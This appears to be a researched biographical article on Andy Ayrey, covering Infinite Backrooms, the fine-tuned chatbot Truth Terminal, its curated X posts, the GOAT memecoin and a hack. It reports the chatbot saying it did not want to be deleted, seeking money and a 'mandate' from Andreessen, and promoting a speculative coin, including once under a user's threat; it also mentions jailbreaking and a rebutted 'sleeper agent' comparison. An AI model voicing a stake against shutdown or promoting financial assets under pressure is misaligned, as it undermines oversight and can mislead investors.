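# Andy Ayrey: from design and performance art in New Zealand to Upward Spiral

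## Ayrey's work in New Zealand before 2024

Andy Ayrey is a designer, artist and independent AI researcher from New Zealand. Ayrey became known in 2024 for making Truth Terminal, a chatbot whose posts from its own account on the social network X set off a cryptocurrency boom.

In December 2024 CoinDesk (2024), a cryptocurrency news site, put Ayrey in the top ten of its list of the industry's most influential figures, alongside Donald Trump, then president-elect, and Larry Fink of the investment firm BlackRock. It identified most people on the list by an employer or public office, but Ayrey by "Truth Terminal". Ayrey had earlier worked as a designer, and the main source for those years is a three-sentence biography.

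### Language models, memes and memecoins

A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to predict the next word, which lets it write and converse. It calculates how likely each possible next word is, picks one of the likelier ones, adds it to the text, and then repeats the process. (Most models work with pieces of words, but the principle is the same.) The choice usually involves some chance, so the same opening can lead to different continuations. Whoever runs the model can ask for ten continuations and keep the one they like best. Someone who sees only the published text will struggle to tell how much of it comes from the model and how much from the operator's taste.

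A model fresh from this training makes a poor assistant. Pirate Wires, an American online publication that profiled Ayrey in 2025, gives the example of a request for help with homework. The model might carry on in the student's voice, with a line such as "I have to get it done tonight", because those words are likely to come next. To turn the model into a product like ChatGPT, a company trains it for several more rounds under human supervision, favouring useful and socially acceptable replies. Part of that work is fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller, chosen set of texts to change how it behaves. Individuals can also fine-tune a model if its developer has released it for others to download and modify, as Meta has with its Llama models. A fine-tuned model keeps much of the original's general knowledge and picks up habits from the new texts, including habits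 that its maker did not mean to teach.

Companies fine-tune models partly for alignment, which means making AI systems act in accordance with human intentions and values. Users can sometimes get around this training with cleverly written requests, which is known as jailbreaking. People disagree about how cautious AI developers should be. Walker's October 2025 BBC profile of Ayrey and the chatbot, *An AI became a crypto millionaire*, describes two camps: people concerned with AI safety, who want society to adopt the technology slowly and carefully, and "accelerationists", who expect it to solve many social problems and think it inhumane to hold it back. The division is rough, since many people who worry about safety work for the companies that build the most powerful systems.

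A meme is an idea, phrase or image that spreads as people copy it from one another, often changing it as they go. The biologist Richard Dawkins introduced the concept, and the cryptocurrency news site Blockworks uses the related word "memetics" for the ways ideas spread. Pirate Wires compares memes to viruses. A person who passes an idea on has to compress it into words, the next person interprets those words a little differently, and occasionally the copying error produces a new idea that spreads better than the old one. On this view, a religion is a large number of memes that spread together. The comparison is loose, since there is no settled way to say where one meme stops and the next begins, but Ayrey uses this vocabulary to talk about AI, and it recurs in nearly everything Ayrey has made since 2024.

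People can make money from this kind of attention through memecoins, which are cryptocurrencies based on a joke or trend. A memecoin's price depends almost wholly on attention. It needs no business or asset behind it, and creating one costs very little. According to Walker, investors often promote a memecoin by picking one that refers to a public figure and giving that person a large amount of it, hoping that the person will talk about it in public and the price will rise. The recipient then has a financial interest in the coin, even if they never asked for it. The same arrangement can easily be used for a fraud that traders call "pump and dump", in which large holders promote a coin to raise its price, sell at the peak and leave everyone else with coins that are almost worthless.

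News reports usually give a memecoin's size as its market capitalisation, the latest price of one coin multiplied by the number of coins. This figure can mislead. If a coin last sold for ten cents and a billion coins exist, its market capitalisation is $100 million, but nobody has paid in that sum, and a large holder who tried to sell everything at once would drive the price down and receive far less than the latest price implies. Reports of what a person's or a chatbot's coins are worth can mislead for the same reason.

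### Constellate and Space for Humanity

Ayrey told Walker that as a child they had used Netscape's browser, which was first released in 1994. According to Pirate Wires, as a teenager Ayrey spent time on the internet forums of the early 2000s and played the online game World of Warcraft, where they enjoyed provoking other players. The forums' humour, which included shock images and deliberate offence, later appeared in Truth Terminal's posts. Neither profile covers Ayrey's education or first jobs.

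The source for Ayrey's working life after that is Space for Humanity, an organisation that wants more people to be able to travel to space. It is best known for the idea of sponsoring seats on spaceflights. According to *Our Work*, people from any walk of life can apply to fly as a "citizen astronaut" and experience the overview effect, a shift in outlook that astronauts have reported on seeing the Earth from space. The organisation hopes that they will afterwards lead others with that wider perspective. It also holds events and launch parties.

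Space for Humanity gives Ayrey's title as "Designer & Technology Strategist" and names Ayrey as the founder of Constellate. It does not explain what Constellate sold or to whom. Ayrey's title and the work described in the biography suggest that Constellate was a design practice, but it could have been a studio with staff or one person working alone. Through Constellate, Ayrey worked in fields including space, care for the planet, education, economic reform and forest protection, which Space for Humanity groups under the phrase "existential hope". Philosophers who write about the long-term future use that phrase as the counterpart of existential risk. Existential risk is the chance of an event that permanently ruins humanity's prospects, and existential hope is the chance of one that makes them far better than anyone had reason to expect. The biography uses the phrase more loosely, for any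 work that might help bring about a flourishing future.

The largest claim in the Space for Humanity biography is that Ayrey handled design and strategy for businesses and nonprofits that ranked among the "most influential" in a movement for "conscious" space exploration. The claim is hard to assess because Space for Humanity names none of these ventures and gives no dates. Organisations often print biographies that their subjects wrote or approved, so it is safest to treat this one as Ayrey's own description of the work. It establishes that Ayrey held a role at Space for Humanity and had founded Constellate, but not how long either lasted, what Ayrey designed or whether the ventures were influential. New Zealand's public register of companies could show when Constellate was incorporated, if Ayrey ever incorporated it there.

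The biography is undated, so placing this work before 2024 is an inference, though a fairly safe one. It calls Ayrey a "digital polymath" and covers subjects from space to forests, but it doesn't mention chatbots or AI. It is hard to imagine anyone leaving those out after October 2024, when Truth Terminal had made Ayrey briefly famous. The biography doesn't mention New Zealand either. Ayrey may well have done the work from there, since a designer can work for clients anywhere, but only the later press profiles mention the country.

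Some of Ayrey's concerns from the design years reappear in the goals on Truth Terminal's website. Walker lists some of these goals in 2025, and among jokes about buying a billionaire are the aims to "create existential hope" and to "plant a LOT of trees". The first phrase appears word for word in Ayrey's Space for Humanity biography, and the second is close to the forest protection that Constellate took on. Ayrey had fine-tuned the chatbot on their own conversations, so both goals could have come from the training texts. Ayrey could also have added them directly, since Walker calls the website "self-maintained" but Ayrey runs the system that maintains it.

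### Designer, artist or researcher

Most of the press coverage dates from October 2024 or later, and journalists disagree about Ayrey's occupation. Know Your Meme's *Truth Terminal*, an entry in an online encyclopaedia of internet culture, calls Ayrey a "designer" in its opening paragraph and an "artist" in a caption. Frauenfelder (2024), in *AI chatbots spawn shock meme cult, birth $258 million crypto empire*, wrote of "an AI researcher named Andy Ayrey", relying on a YouTuber, Nate B. Jones. Burt Helm, in the technology news site The Information, described "an artist and web designer who lives in rural New Zealand" and likes to tinker with language models. Helm wrote that the AI experiments were a "quirky passion project" until the investor Marc Andreessen took an interest. Agnew, in *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*, an interview for the Collective Intelligence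 Project, called Ayrey a "researcher". A year after the first wave of articles, Walker called Ayrey "a performance artist and independent researcher from Wellington, New Zealand".

The two locations need not conflict, since Walker wrote where Ayrey is from, Helm wrote where Ayrey was living, and their articles appeared many months apart. Neither journalist discusses the difference.

"Performance artist" is the most surprising of these labels, because nothing in the Space for Humanity biography suggests it. A performance artist's work consists of the artist's own actions, usually before an audience. Walker names no earlier performance by Ayrey, and none from before 2024 has turned up elsewhere. This is weak evidence that there were none, since small live events often leave no trace online. The closest lead is in the interview with Agnew, where Ayrey mentions experience of "burn culture". This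 is the scene around Burning Man, a yearly gathering in the Nevada desert, and its offshoots in other countries, where attendees make the art and put on the shows themselves. Ayrey does not tell Agnew about making or performing anything at these events.

Truth Terminal, however, was described as performance art early on. On 25 October 2024, almost a year before the BBC profile, Lazar (2024) placed the chatbot somewhere between performance art, eccentric alignment research and a pump-and-dump scheme in *The Rise and Fall (and Rise Again) of the First AI Agent*. An editor of a draft for Wikipedia's *Truth Terminal* went further and wrote that Ayrey considers the account a type of performance art. The draft is unreliable, since it misspells Ayrey's name in two different ways. If it is right on this point, the simplest explanation of Walker's label is that a description of the chatbot was extended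 to the person who ran it. The label would then be fair enough for 2025, when Ayrey had spent more than a year choosing a chatbot's posts in front of a large audience, but it would not be evidence about his years in design. Ayrey may also have told Walker about older work that was left out of the article.

In posts on X from October 2024, quoted by Know Your Meme, Ayrey preferred the language of research and called Truth Terminal "a study in memetic contagion". "Independent" means that Ayrey worked without a post at a university or an AI company, which is common among people who probe chatbots for odd behaviour, and Lazar describes a collection of such researchers around the project. But the researcher label, like the artist one, lacks support from before 2024, since none of the profiles mentions an earlier AI project of Ayrey's. According to Pirate Wires, Ayrey began long conversations with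 Claude 3 Opus, a language model from Anthropic, when it came out early in 2024. Of the press's labels, only "designer" has any support from Ayrey's earlier career, and that support comes from a single undated biography.

Ayrey moved quickly from design to AI. By 19 March 2024 he was telling his followers on X about Infinite Backrooms, a website of automated conversations between two copies of the Anthropic model. According to Know Your Meme, the site's first address was on Webflow, a service that web designers use to lay out and publish pages without coding them by hand.

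## Infinite Backrooms and the making of Truth Terminal

Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus on 4 March 2024, according to Know Your Meme's *Claude Backrooms*, and on 19 March Ayrey announced a site publishing conversations from the model. Between those dates, Ayrey talked to it at length through Anthropic's developer interface. Pirate Wires reports that Ayrey treated it as an intelligent, cautious being with interests of its own. The model refused dangerous requests but would discuss consciousness or disappearing into a void for as long as Ayrey liked. Ayrey gradually pushed it past its usual behaviour as a polite assistant, and its replies grew stranger.

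Other people were getting similar results. *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (Shanahan and Singler, 2024) examines two conversations that Shanahan, of Imperial College London, had with the same model that March, one of them 43,000 words long. Some companies had trained their chatbots to flatly deny being conscious, but Claude 3 would discuss the question after modest coaxing, and a user could then steer it towards religion. Shanahan and Singler suggest thinking of this as role play, in which the model plays a character discussing its own consciousness. If that is right, the strange replies reveal a good deal about the model's training texts and the person steering it, but very little about what the model might believe.

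### Two copies of Claude

Ayrey then automated the conversations, partly to free up their evenings. A chatbot normally receives a transcript of the whole conversation so far and writes the next reply, while a person writes the other side. Ayrey connected two copies of Opus so that each copy's reply became the other's next input, and the exchange could continue with nobody typing. Both copies had the same training, so neither was likely to return the conversation to everyday subjects, and any theme that became established stayed in the transcript that both were continuing.

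This kind of work was close to what Ayrey had done before. In *Is an AI that developed its own meme-based religion...*, an October 2024 Daily Dot article, Ettinger found that Ayrey's website listed mostly web design and operational automation.

One copy of Claude played a computer and the other played its user. Ayrey took the idea of the simulated computer from Karan Malhotra, the founder of the AI company Nous Research, who had posted a version on X on 15 March. Know Your Meme describes the copy playing the user as being in its default state, while Pirate Wires reports that Ayrey had steeped it in talk of self-awareness. The Pirate Wires account seems more accurate, because Know Your Meme also says that the site's instructions encouraged the models to explore the nature of cognition.

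*Truth Terminal a reconstruction of events*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, says that Ayrey fine-tuned Claude on material from 4chan, an anonymous message board known for offensive humour. A correction on the same page says that he only gave Claude long and unusual instructions. The correction is almost certainly right, since Anthropic does not release Claude Opus for others to download and retrain. The post also says that Ayrey raised the model's temperature, which controls how randomly it chooses each word. If one word is four times as likely as another at a temperature of 1, it is only twice as likely at a temperature of 2. At higher temperatures, unlikely words appear more often and the text wanders sooner.

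The site held just over 200 conversations in its first weeks and eventually about 9,000. Ayrey told Pirate Wires that in about a third of them the models converged on ideas from Hinduism, Taoism and Buddhism. In some, the two copies acted out evaporating into the void, and in others they tried to "fuse" and finish each other's sentences. Ayrey did not explain the basis for that fraction. The general pattern has better support, because Janus, a pseudonymous researcher who ran similar experiments with Claude, remarked on the recurring themes the day the site launched.

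It is less clear that the themes arose by themselves. One of Shanahan's conversations also began with a set-up inspired by Malhotra's, and soon became a creation myth. Shanahan then introduced the future Buddha of Buddhist prophecy, and the model played that role. A simulated computer with godlike powers is likely to prompt religious language, so these results and Ayrey's are not fully independent.

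### The Goatse religion and the LLMtheism paper

One conversation turned to Goatse, a sexually explicit shock image that pranksters have tricked people into opening since 1999. The conversation produced a mock scripture in which the image is a divine revelation and the sacred and the profane are the same thing. The text has several names, including the "Goatse Gospels" and the "Gnosis of Goatse". Ayrey told Pirate Wires that it was "actually quite a sticky meme" and was struck that two AIs had come up with it.

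Pirate Wires credits the two copies of Claude with inventing the religion, but Walker writes that Ayrey's "goading" helped. There is some reason to prefer Walker's version. Pirate Wires itself reports that Ayrey asked Claude for memes about Goatse and Claude refused, so Ayrey was also bringing the image into conversations, though it is unclear whether this happened before the scripture appeared. Ayrey also picked this conversation out of thousands. A religion that appeared once and was noticed by someone who already found the image funny is weaker evidence about language models than one that appeared repeatedly.

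Ayrey used Opus to write a paper about it, *When AIs Play God(se): The Emergent Heresies of LLMtheism*. "LLMtheism" is the paper's word for religions that large language models (LLMs) generate. According to the LessWrong post, the copy of Claude that helped draft the paper had taken no part in the Infinite Backrooms conversations. TechCrunch's *The promise and warning of Truth Terminal* (2024) calls the paper unpublished. This seems to mean that it never appeared in a journal or at a conference, since the LessWrong post links to a copy and Ettinger quotes from one.

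The paper argues that language models now write with such coherence and creativity that their religious ideas might "break human cognitive and cultural constraints". Part of Ayrey's reasoning, as Ettinger reports it, is that people took a long time to develop a philosophy such as utilitarianism, and a model that produces new combinations of ideas all day should reach equally important ideas much sooner.

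However, producing ideas quickly is different from recognising the good ones, and in this case Ayrey picked them out. Shanahan and Singler also give a reason to doubt that the ideas go beyond human culture. They traced the imagery in Shanahan's conversations to scriptures, science fiction, small intellectual movements and online communities. They accept that a model does more than repeat its training texts, but they describe it as freely blending existing motifs. The Goatse scripture fits that description well, since it combines mystical paradoxes with an internet joke from 1999.

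Ayrey may not have meant the argument entirely seriously. In a post of 21 October 2024, quoted in IQ.wiki's *Andy Ayrey*, Ayrey called the paper "a shitpost of a research paper", meaning a deliberately silly one. According to the same post, the paper mattered anyway because it turned one odd conversation into a document that later went into the training data of a new model.

### How Ayrey trained Truth Terminal

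Ayrey wanted a model that talked like Ayrey, so that it could take their place in an endless conversation with Claude. Ayrey started with a version of Meta's Llama with 70 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and fine-tuned it on their own chats with Opus. According to TechCrunch, these chats included brainstorming for new ventures, research and journal entries, and the training data also included the LLMtheism paper.

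Ayrey put the total at "maybe 500 megabytes" in the interview with Agnew. A megabyte holds about 170,000 English words, so 500 megabytes would be around 85 million words. Spread over the days between the release of Claude 3 and Truth Terminal's first post, that is roughly 800,000 words a day, far more than one person could type or read. The estimate may be loose. The file could also have included automated conversations or repeated text, since a program that saves everything it sends to a chatbot will save the start of a conversation again at every turn.

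According to the LessWrong post, the data instead consisted of about 500 of the strangest Infinite Backrooms conversations plus the paper. That is hard to reconcile with the 500-megabyte figure, because each conversation would have to be about four times as long as Shanahan's 43,000-word one. Ayrey's own statements about the file's contents deserve more weight, and they consistently point to Ayrey's chats with Claude.

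Ayrey told Pirate Wires that a mistake in the code "oversampled" the moments when Ayrey had said something that made Claude refuse, and that these exchanges became the bulk of the training data. For example, if refusals made up 5 of every 100 exchanges, and the code included each of them twenty times and every other exchange once, the model would train on 100 copies of refusals and 95 of everything else. An error like this can change a model's character a great deal. Because this model was learning to imitate Ayrey, it learned mostly from Ayrey at their most provocative, and very little from the curious and reflective conversations that Ayrey had wanted it to copy.

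Ayrey is the only source for this error. They gave Agnew a similar account, saying that the model had trained on "a sort of corruption" of their chats. The error would explain the chatbot's crude and attention-seeking manner, but the paper and the many dirty jokes in the data would explain much of it too. Without the training file, nobody can say how much the error added.

Ayrey has also given Walker an explanation that puts less weight on the fine-tuning data. Ayrey suggests that the chatbot's humour and style were already somewhere in Llama and that fine-tuning only gave access to them, because the chatbot talks about far more than Ayrey ever discussed with Claude. The relative sizes of the datasets make this plausible. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on 15 trillion tokens, or pieces of words, according to Slator's *Introducing Llama 3.1*. The 500 megabytes of fine-tuning data is about 125 million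 tokens, less than a hundred-thousandth as much.

When Ayrey first switched the model on, it said that it did not want to be deleted and was sad when Ayrey turned it off. Ayrey noticed that this resembled what AI safety researchers worry about, and also found it funny. Shanahan and Singler point out that a chatbot of that period did no computing between turns, so it could not have been brooding about deletion during that time. A model trained on long conversations about machine consciousness would be likely to produce such lines in any case. Ayrey told Agnew that language models are "really good simulations of people" and that there is a deep risk in treating them as if they had a soul.

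### The launch date and the version of Llama

Truth Terminal first posted on X on 17 June 2024. Walker and the LessWrong post both give this date, and Know Your Meme reproduces the post: "hello I am online and ready to dispense truths." But according to Pirate Wires, Ayrey woke up with the idea for the model one morning in July and opened the account that month. X dates every post, so June is right. The magazine may have confused the launch with early July, when the account attracted wide attention and Marc Andreessen offered it money.

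The LessWrong post names the model as Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, but Meta released Llama 3.1 on 23 July 2024, five weeks after Truth Terminal's first post. (Slator misprints the year as 2023.) Truth Terminal most likely launched on the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, which came out on 18 April 2024. Ayrey may have moved to Llama 3.1 later, which would explain the mix-up. Know Your Meme describes Truth Terminal as a Claude chatbot, which contradicts Ayrey's account.

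The account did not mention Goatse for its first three weeks. On 5 July it announced that it was switching to 4chan for its information, and within three days it was posting about the Goatse gospels. The LessWrong post compares this to a "sleeper agent", a model with a hidden behaviour set off by a particular trigger. The comparison is weak because the chatbot had the Goatse paper in its training data, its recent posts influenced its next ones, and Ayrey was choosing which posts appeared. Together these could easily produce a late start without a hidden trigger.

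### How a post reaches X

Truth Terminal uses X through World Interface, a program by Ayrey, who says it lets the model run its own computer, browse the web and talk to other AIs. The program shows the model its social media feed as text. The model replies with more text, and a line in the right format works as a command to post. Walker observes that X seems to be the chatbot's favourite application by far. This may be because the on-screen text, reproduced in the LessWrong post, includes a reminder always to go back to Twitter.

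No command takes effect without Ayrey. The model produces several possible continuations, which Ayrey calls branches. Ayrey picks one, has the model continue from there, and repeats this until there is something worth posting. With five branches at each of three steps, for example, Ayrey would be choosing one of 125 possible texts to post. Ayrey told Walker that if the chatbot is about to post something truly harmful, such as a call to riot, they ask it for more responses. Otherwise they try to choose the answer that best represents its intent.

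Ayrey has been open about supervising Truth Terminal's posts. In July 2024 they wrote on X that "there's no unsupervised posting yet". That October they said they had the account's log-in details but did not write its posts, and had deleted only two, both of which showed the Goatse image. On 20 October, an X user proposed a community note, preserved by Birdwatch Archive (2024), that called the chatbot "semi-autonomous" and said its creator curated and posted its output. Two days later, a podcast summary by Ben Horowitz and Marc Andreessen (2024), *Truth Terminal*, called it an "autonomous chatbot" that generates its posts "independently". The note is more accurate, because Ayrey decides which of the model's posts are published.

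Ayrey says they cannot choose freely. "I can't cheat. I have to let it tweet," they told Walker, comparing the chatbot to a badly behaved dog that had ended up walking its owner. Ayrey set this rule for themselves, and an outsider could check it only by comparing the posts with the branches Ayrey rejected. The rule also depends on Ayrey's judgement of what the model intends, which is hardest to make when the branches conflict. The selection matters much less when the branches are all consistent, and Ayrey says they checked for this before approving the chatbot's endorsement of the memecoin GOAT.

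Fabian Stelzer, a cognitive scientist who founded the AI company Glif, told Walker that interest in Truth Terminal is "a bit like an audience wanting to suspend ...". People pretend that the chatbot is more real than it is, and Stelzer thinks this is useful practice for a time when such systems may be real. For now, he says, the systems want nothing, and between prompts "they're kind of dead".

Stelzer's point about prompts concerns whether the chatbot has an inner life, not who controls the account. Ayrey could set a timer to prompt the model every hour and publish every post automatically. The account would then run without a person, but the model would be no more conscious than before. Ayrey says this would be easy but "irresponsible", so the approval step is a choice. Even Ayrey seems unsure where the agency lies. In the interview with Agnew, they said that many people were calling Truth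 Terminal an agent, asked "what is the agent here?", and suggested that it might be the model, the bot or the ideas that people felt an urge to spread.

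## The Andreessen grant, the GOAT memecoin and the hack

### Andreessen's $50,000 grant

Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, began following Truth Terminal when it had only a few dozen followers, according to The Information. International Business Times' *Permissionless Funding* describes how he and the chatbot discussed money in public posts in July 2024, when the account was less than a month old. Truth Terminal posted that the two were talking "about buying me and releasing me", but that it refused to be bought and wanted a "mandate" that people would respect its intentions. Andreessen replied that he thought it wanted to buy him. He then suggested a grant instead of an investment and asked what it needed.

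The chatbot asked for a processor of its own, $10,000 to $15,000 for "AI tunings", and $20,000 to $30,000 for "financial security" in case it became less able to make money. Ettinger reported that it also asked for a stipend for its creator. Andreessen agreed and sent about 0.866 bitcoin, then worth $50,000. Ayrey confirmed the payment.

In an October 2024 podcast with his business partner, Ben Horowitz, Andreessen explained how he had checked the project. ChainCatcher's *a16z Talks GOAT* (2024) is a transcript that was translated and then translated back, so its wording is loose (Goatse becomes "gochi") and it seems to give some of Andreessen's lines to Horowitz. According to the transcript, Andreessen at first suspected that Ayrey was a comic genius writing the posts by hand. The two exchanged private messages for a few months, and Ayrey sent him many of the model's conversations. Andreessen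 concluded that anyone faking them would have to be the funniest person in the world or have a lot of free time.

This is a reasonable argument against a human ghostwriter, but it does not show how much Ayrey contributed by choosing among the model's outputs, and the conversations came from Ayrey. The timing is also odd, because Truth Terminal had existed for only a few weeks when Andreessen paid. Either most of those months of messages came after the grant, or he misremembered how long they lasted.

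In the podcast, Andreessen called the money an unconditional research grant and said that sending it to the chatbot was in practice the same as sending it to Ayrey. He had considered a formal investment, but the chatbot had no coherent business plan. He said the chatbot had paid Ayrey $1,000 of the grant to build it an image-generation tool, leaving $49,000. Ettinger found that whoever controlled the wallet had moved most of the bitcoin through a series of other wallets. People do this to hide where money goes, but also to put it somewhere safer, so the transfers alone are not evidence of wrongdoing.

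### The launch and price of GOAT

Truth Terminal was talking about a cryptocurrency before it had any money. It told Andreessen it planned a token that people could buy only after interacting enough with the bot. In a later conversation that Ettinger quotes, its goals included launching a token to raise $5 million. The podcast summary by Horowitz and Andreessen gets the order wrong when it credits the grant with sparking this ambition.

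That autumn the chatbot posted about a "new species of goatse" and promised to keep writing until "Goatseus Maximus" existed, Pirate Wires reports. On 10 October 2024 somebody created a memecoin with that name, GOAT for short, on Pump.fun, a website where anyone can make a coin in a few clicks. CoinGecko's *Goatseus Maximus* identifies the creator only by a username. Lazar reports that Truth Terminal then had an exchange with Fi, another AI account that had recently inspired its own coin, and that an X user then asked Truth Terminal for a wallet address so that people could send it GOAT. Truth Terminal replied with one and was soon promoting the coin.

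Ayrey says they asked the model the question repeatedly before approving the endorsement, a sensible precaution against publishing a fluke. The test showed that the model's answer was stable, but a model trained on the Goatse scripture, and reading replies from people excited about a Goatse coin, was unlikely to answer differently. Ayrey still had to decide whether an account with tens of thousands of followers should promote a speculative asset.

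GOAT's market capitalisation passed $250 million within about a week, by Ettinger's count, and The Information put it above $500 million after ten days. CoinMarketCap's *Goatseus Maximus price* dates the peak to 17 November, when one coin cost $1.36, about 70,000 times its low on launch day. With almost a billion coins, GOAT was then worth about $1.36 billion on paper.

Buyers cared a lot about whether an AI was behind the account. Lazar reports that the price plunged in October when someone noticed a spelling mistake in a post and concluded that a human had written it. The inference was wrong, since language models can misspell words, but the drop shows how much the price depended on a belief that only Ayrey could confirm.

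GOAT later lost nearly all of its value. MarketBeat's *Goatseus Maximus Crypto Price Prediction, Value and Chart (GOAT)* put it at $78.8 million on 4 September 2025, and the BBC put it at about $80 million that October. In 2026 CoinGecko listed it at $14.1 million, 99% below its peak, and ranked it 998th among cryptocurrencies. Most of the remaining trading is in perpetual futures, which are contracts for betting on the price without owning the coin. Their daily volume was 28 times that of the coin itself.

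### Fartcoin and the wallets

GOAT's success led fans and scammers to create thousands of other coins in the chatbot's honour. Many of them sent the chatbot some of their coins in the hope of a mention. Fartcoin, another token inspired by the chatbot's posts, was the most successful and reached a market capitalisation of $2.4 billion in January 2025, according to Pirate Wires.

Truth Terminal's wallet grew with these gifts. It held just under $500,000 about a week after GOAT's launch. By Lazar's account it passed $1 million on 20 October, when its 1.93 million GOAT reached 52 cents each. In early 2025 CryptoRank valued the portfolio at $43 million. Walker's BBC profile gives two peaks, $50 million and $66 million. Prices were moving fast, so both could be right if they come from different days, or they may reflect different ways of counting. Unless the chatbot received far more GOAT later,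 the coin can account for only a small part of these last three totals, because 1.93 million coins were worth about $2.6 million even at the coin's November peak.

CryptoRank adds that the chatbot could not readily sell these tokens without more or less killing the projects behind them. Memecoins often trade against a pool that holds both coins and money, and a common rule keeps the two quantities multiplied together constant. Suppose that a pool holds 10 million coins and $1 million, so that a coin costs 10 cents. Someone with another 10 million coins appears to own $1 million. If they sell all of them, the pool ends up with 20 million coins and $500,000. The seller has received half the apparent value, and the price has fallen to 2.5 cents for everyone else. (This leaves out fees and any new buyers.)

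One way around the problem is to sell privately, as Ayrey did with Fartcoin in early 2025, on condition that the tokens be "held responsibly", according to Jakobson's *Truth Terminal Founder Sells its Fartcoin Holdings to Secure AI's Future*. ChainCatcher's *Truth Terminal established a foundation and completed off-exchange trading of FARTCOIN* reports that Ayrey had discussed with a financial committee how to manage the wallet without disturbing the market. A private sale spares other holders an immediate fall in the price, but the buyer can still sell later, and a condition as vague as "responsibly" would be hard to enforce.

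Ayrey also personally held 1.25 million GOAT, according to their October 2024 post summarised in ChainCatcher's *Truth Terminal Founder*. Other people had given them the tokens, and they had passed some on to friends and AI researchers. Ayrey said they had not traded since the excitement began, because they knew too much about how the chatbot worked for trading to be fair. This leaves open whether they bought or sold any GOAT before then. Lazar valued the holding at more than $800,000 on 25 October. It would have been worth $1.7 million at GOAT's peak and less than $18,000 at CoinGecko's 2026 price.

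In the same post, Ayrey said that they managed the chatbot's wallet and would leave its holdings alone until there was a transparent way to make decisions about them. For the first months, the main protection against misuse was therefore Ayrey's promise. The wallet now belongs to the Truth Collective, which Ayrey set up in early 2025, and withdrawals need approval from both Ayrey and a council. The council's independence depends on who chooses its members.

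### The hack of Ayrey's X account

On 29 October 2024, less than three weeks after GOAT's launch, someone took over Ayrey's personal X account and used it to promote a new token. The scam netted about $600,000. Some people suspected that Ayrey had staged the hack, since a person with a large following can launch a coin, sell it to their followers and blame a hacker. For the first few hours, a staged hack looks the same as a real one.

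The best evidence against this theory comes from ZachXBT, a pseudonymous investigator who traces stolen cryptocurrency. In late November, *ZachXBT's latest investigation* (ZachXBT, 2024) linked the hack to takeovers of at least eight other accounts on X and Instagram, including those of McDonald's, the singer Usher and a Japanese aquarium. Together the thefts brought in about $3.5 million. The hackers controlled Ayrey's account for several days and promoted six tokens, which made $2.178 million, more than 60% of the total. The $600,000 figure covers only one token, so the two amounts are compatible. CryptoRank names four of the six as RNA, TRUTH, INFINITY and WOAH.

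ZachXBT could trace the money because anyone can look up transfers on a public blockchain. On 30 October, a wallet used in the scams on Ayrey's account sent 169 SOL, the currency of the Solana blockchain, to a casino deposit address. That address had also received money from the Usher and aquarium hacks. Online casinos generally give each customer a separate deposit address, which suggests that the payments were linked to a single gambler. ZachXBT also found that some of the proceeds from Ayrey's account paid for the launch of a scam coin on the rapper Wiz Khalifa's account a few days later.

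ZachXBT accused Serpent, an Australian former professional Fortnite player, of helping to carry out the thefts and gambling away the proceeds. The Defiant reported the accusation on 27 November. Where money passed through a casino or an exchange service, ZachXBT traced it by matching deposits with withdrawals made soon afterwards, and such matches can be coincidences. But ZachXBT also had recordings in which Serpent shared a screen while gambling and revealed some of the addresses.

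ZachXBT's report makes it very unlikely that Ayrey staged the hack. The series of hacks began with McDonald's on 21 August, seven weeks before GOAT existed. To stage it, Ayrey would have had to join a group that was already robbing other people's followers, or let it use his account and keep at least a large part of the money. Nothing in the report suggests either. Ayrey later told Pirate Wires that the hacker was "some dude in Australia" who had wasted the money in online casinos. This matches ZachXBT's findings but probably isn't independent confirmation, since the report had already been public for months.

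### Criticisms about money

The accusations of fraud rested on more than the hack. Ayrey held GOAT, chose which of the chatbot's posts to publish, and could see that those posts moved the price, so he was well placed to run a pump and dump. Lazar added another reason for suspicion in October 2024, when he wrote that GOAT's creator was unknown but that Ayrey had "signaled an intention to do something like this back in August".

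Ayrey's general reply, quoted in Blockworks' *An absurdist AI bot sparked a viral memecoin. Welcome to the future?*, was that they were "not a crypto person at all". This fits poorly with the hint in August, though someone can plan a token without knowing much about the market. The hint is weak evidence that Ayrey launched GOAT, because the chatbot had been announcing a token since July and anyone who followed it could have had the same idea. Ayrey's disclosed holdings, about an eighth of one per cent of all GOAT, were also small for a secret founder. An undisclosed wallet could hold more, but nobody has connected one to Ayrey.

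Ayrey had a conflict of interest even if they never sold a coin, because people who control a promoter's account should not normally own what it promotes. Ayrey's promise not to trade dealt with part of the problem. But they also gave coins to friends and researchers, who were not obviously bound by the same promise and could have profited from posts that Ayrey approved.

Others objected to the story that an AI had earned a fortune. One sceptic quoted by Ettinger said that the wallet was full because people had sent it memecoins for free, and that the chatbot had neither made the money by trading with Andreessen's grant nor planned anything. The first point is clearly right. The second is harder to judge, because the chatbot had posted for months about wanting a token and money, and people responded to those posts. Lazar calls Ayrey "the agent's agent", a description that allows for the chatbot's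 influence. In his account, Ayrey acts for the chatbot after consulting it, and people who tried to trick it into sending them money were wasting their time because it could not transfer anything without Ayrey.

The chatbot's money was better protected than its posts were against people who wanted it to promote tokens. Ayrey told Pirate Wires that the chatbot once posted about a token because an account had threatened to throw it into a bathtub with a microwave. Ayrey would have had to approve that post, like any other. Ayrey eventually added a filter that reduced the chatbot's exchanges about cryptocurrency.

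Kevin Munger, a political scientist, has criticised the arrangement as bots persuading people to pay their owners. His objection does not depend on fraud. Andreessen's remark that his grant in effect went to Ayrey supports it, as does the chatbot's request for a stipend for its creator. Ayrey treats the money as Truth Terminal's own, and said in October 2024 that it would go to a legal entity designed around the chatbot's needs. This would restrict Ayrey if the entity could refuse him, but people would still have to decide what a language model needs, and Ayrey is the person who interprets its wishes. According to Pirate Wires, Truth Terminal has repeatedly offered to give Ayrey all its memecoin money. The magazine presents this as a sign that the chatbot is becoming kinder, but accepting the offer would produce the result Munger objects to.

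## Upward Spiral and Ayrey's present public role

On 29 October 2024, the day a hacker took over Ayrey's X account, the cryptocurrency media site blocmates advertised an interview with Ayrey that included "Early ALPHA on Andy's Startup". (Alpha is traders' slang for information that few people have yet.) The interview, *Truth Terminal Creator Andy Ayrey on GOAT, AI Agents & Meme Coins* (2024), is the earliest dated reference to what was probably Upward Spiral. Ayrey was running the lab by the time Pirate Wires profiled them in 2025 and most likely founded it in late 2024, though no source gives an exact date.

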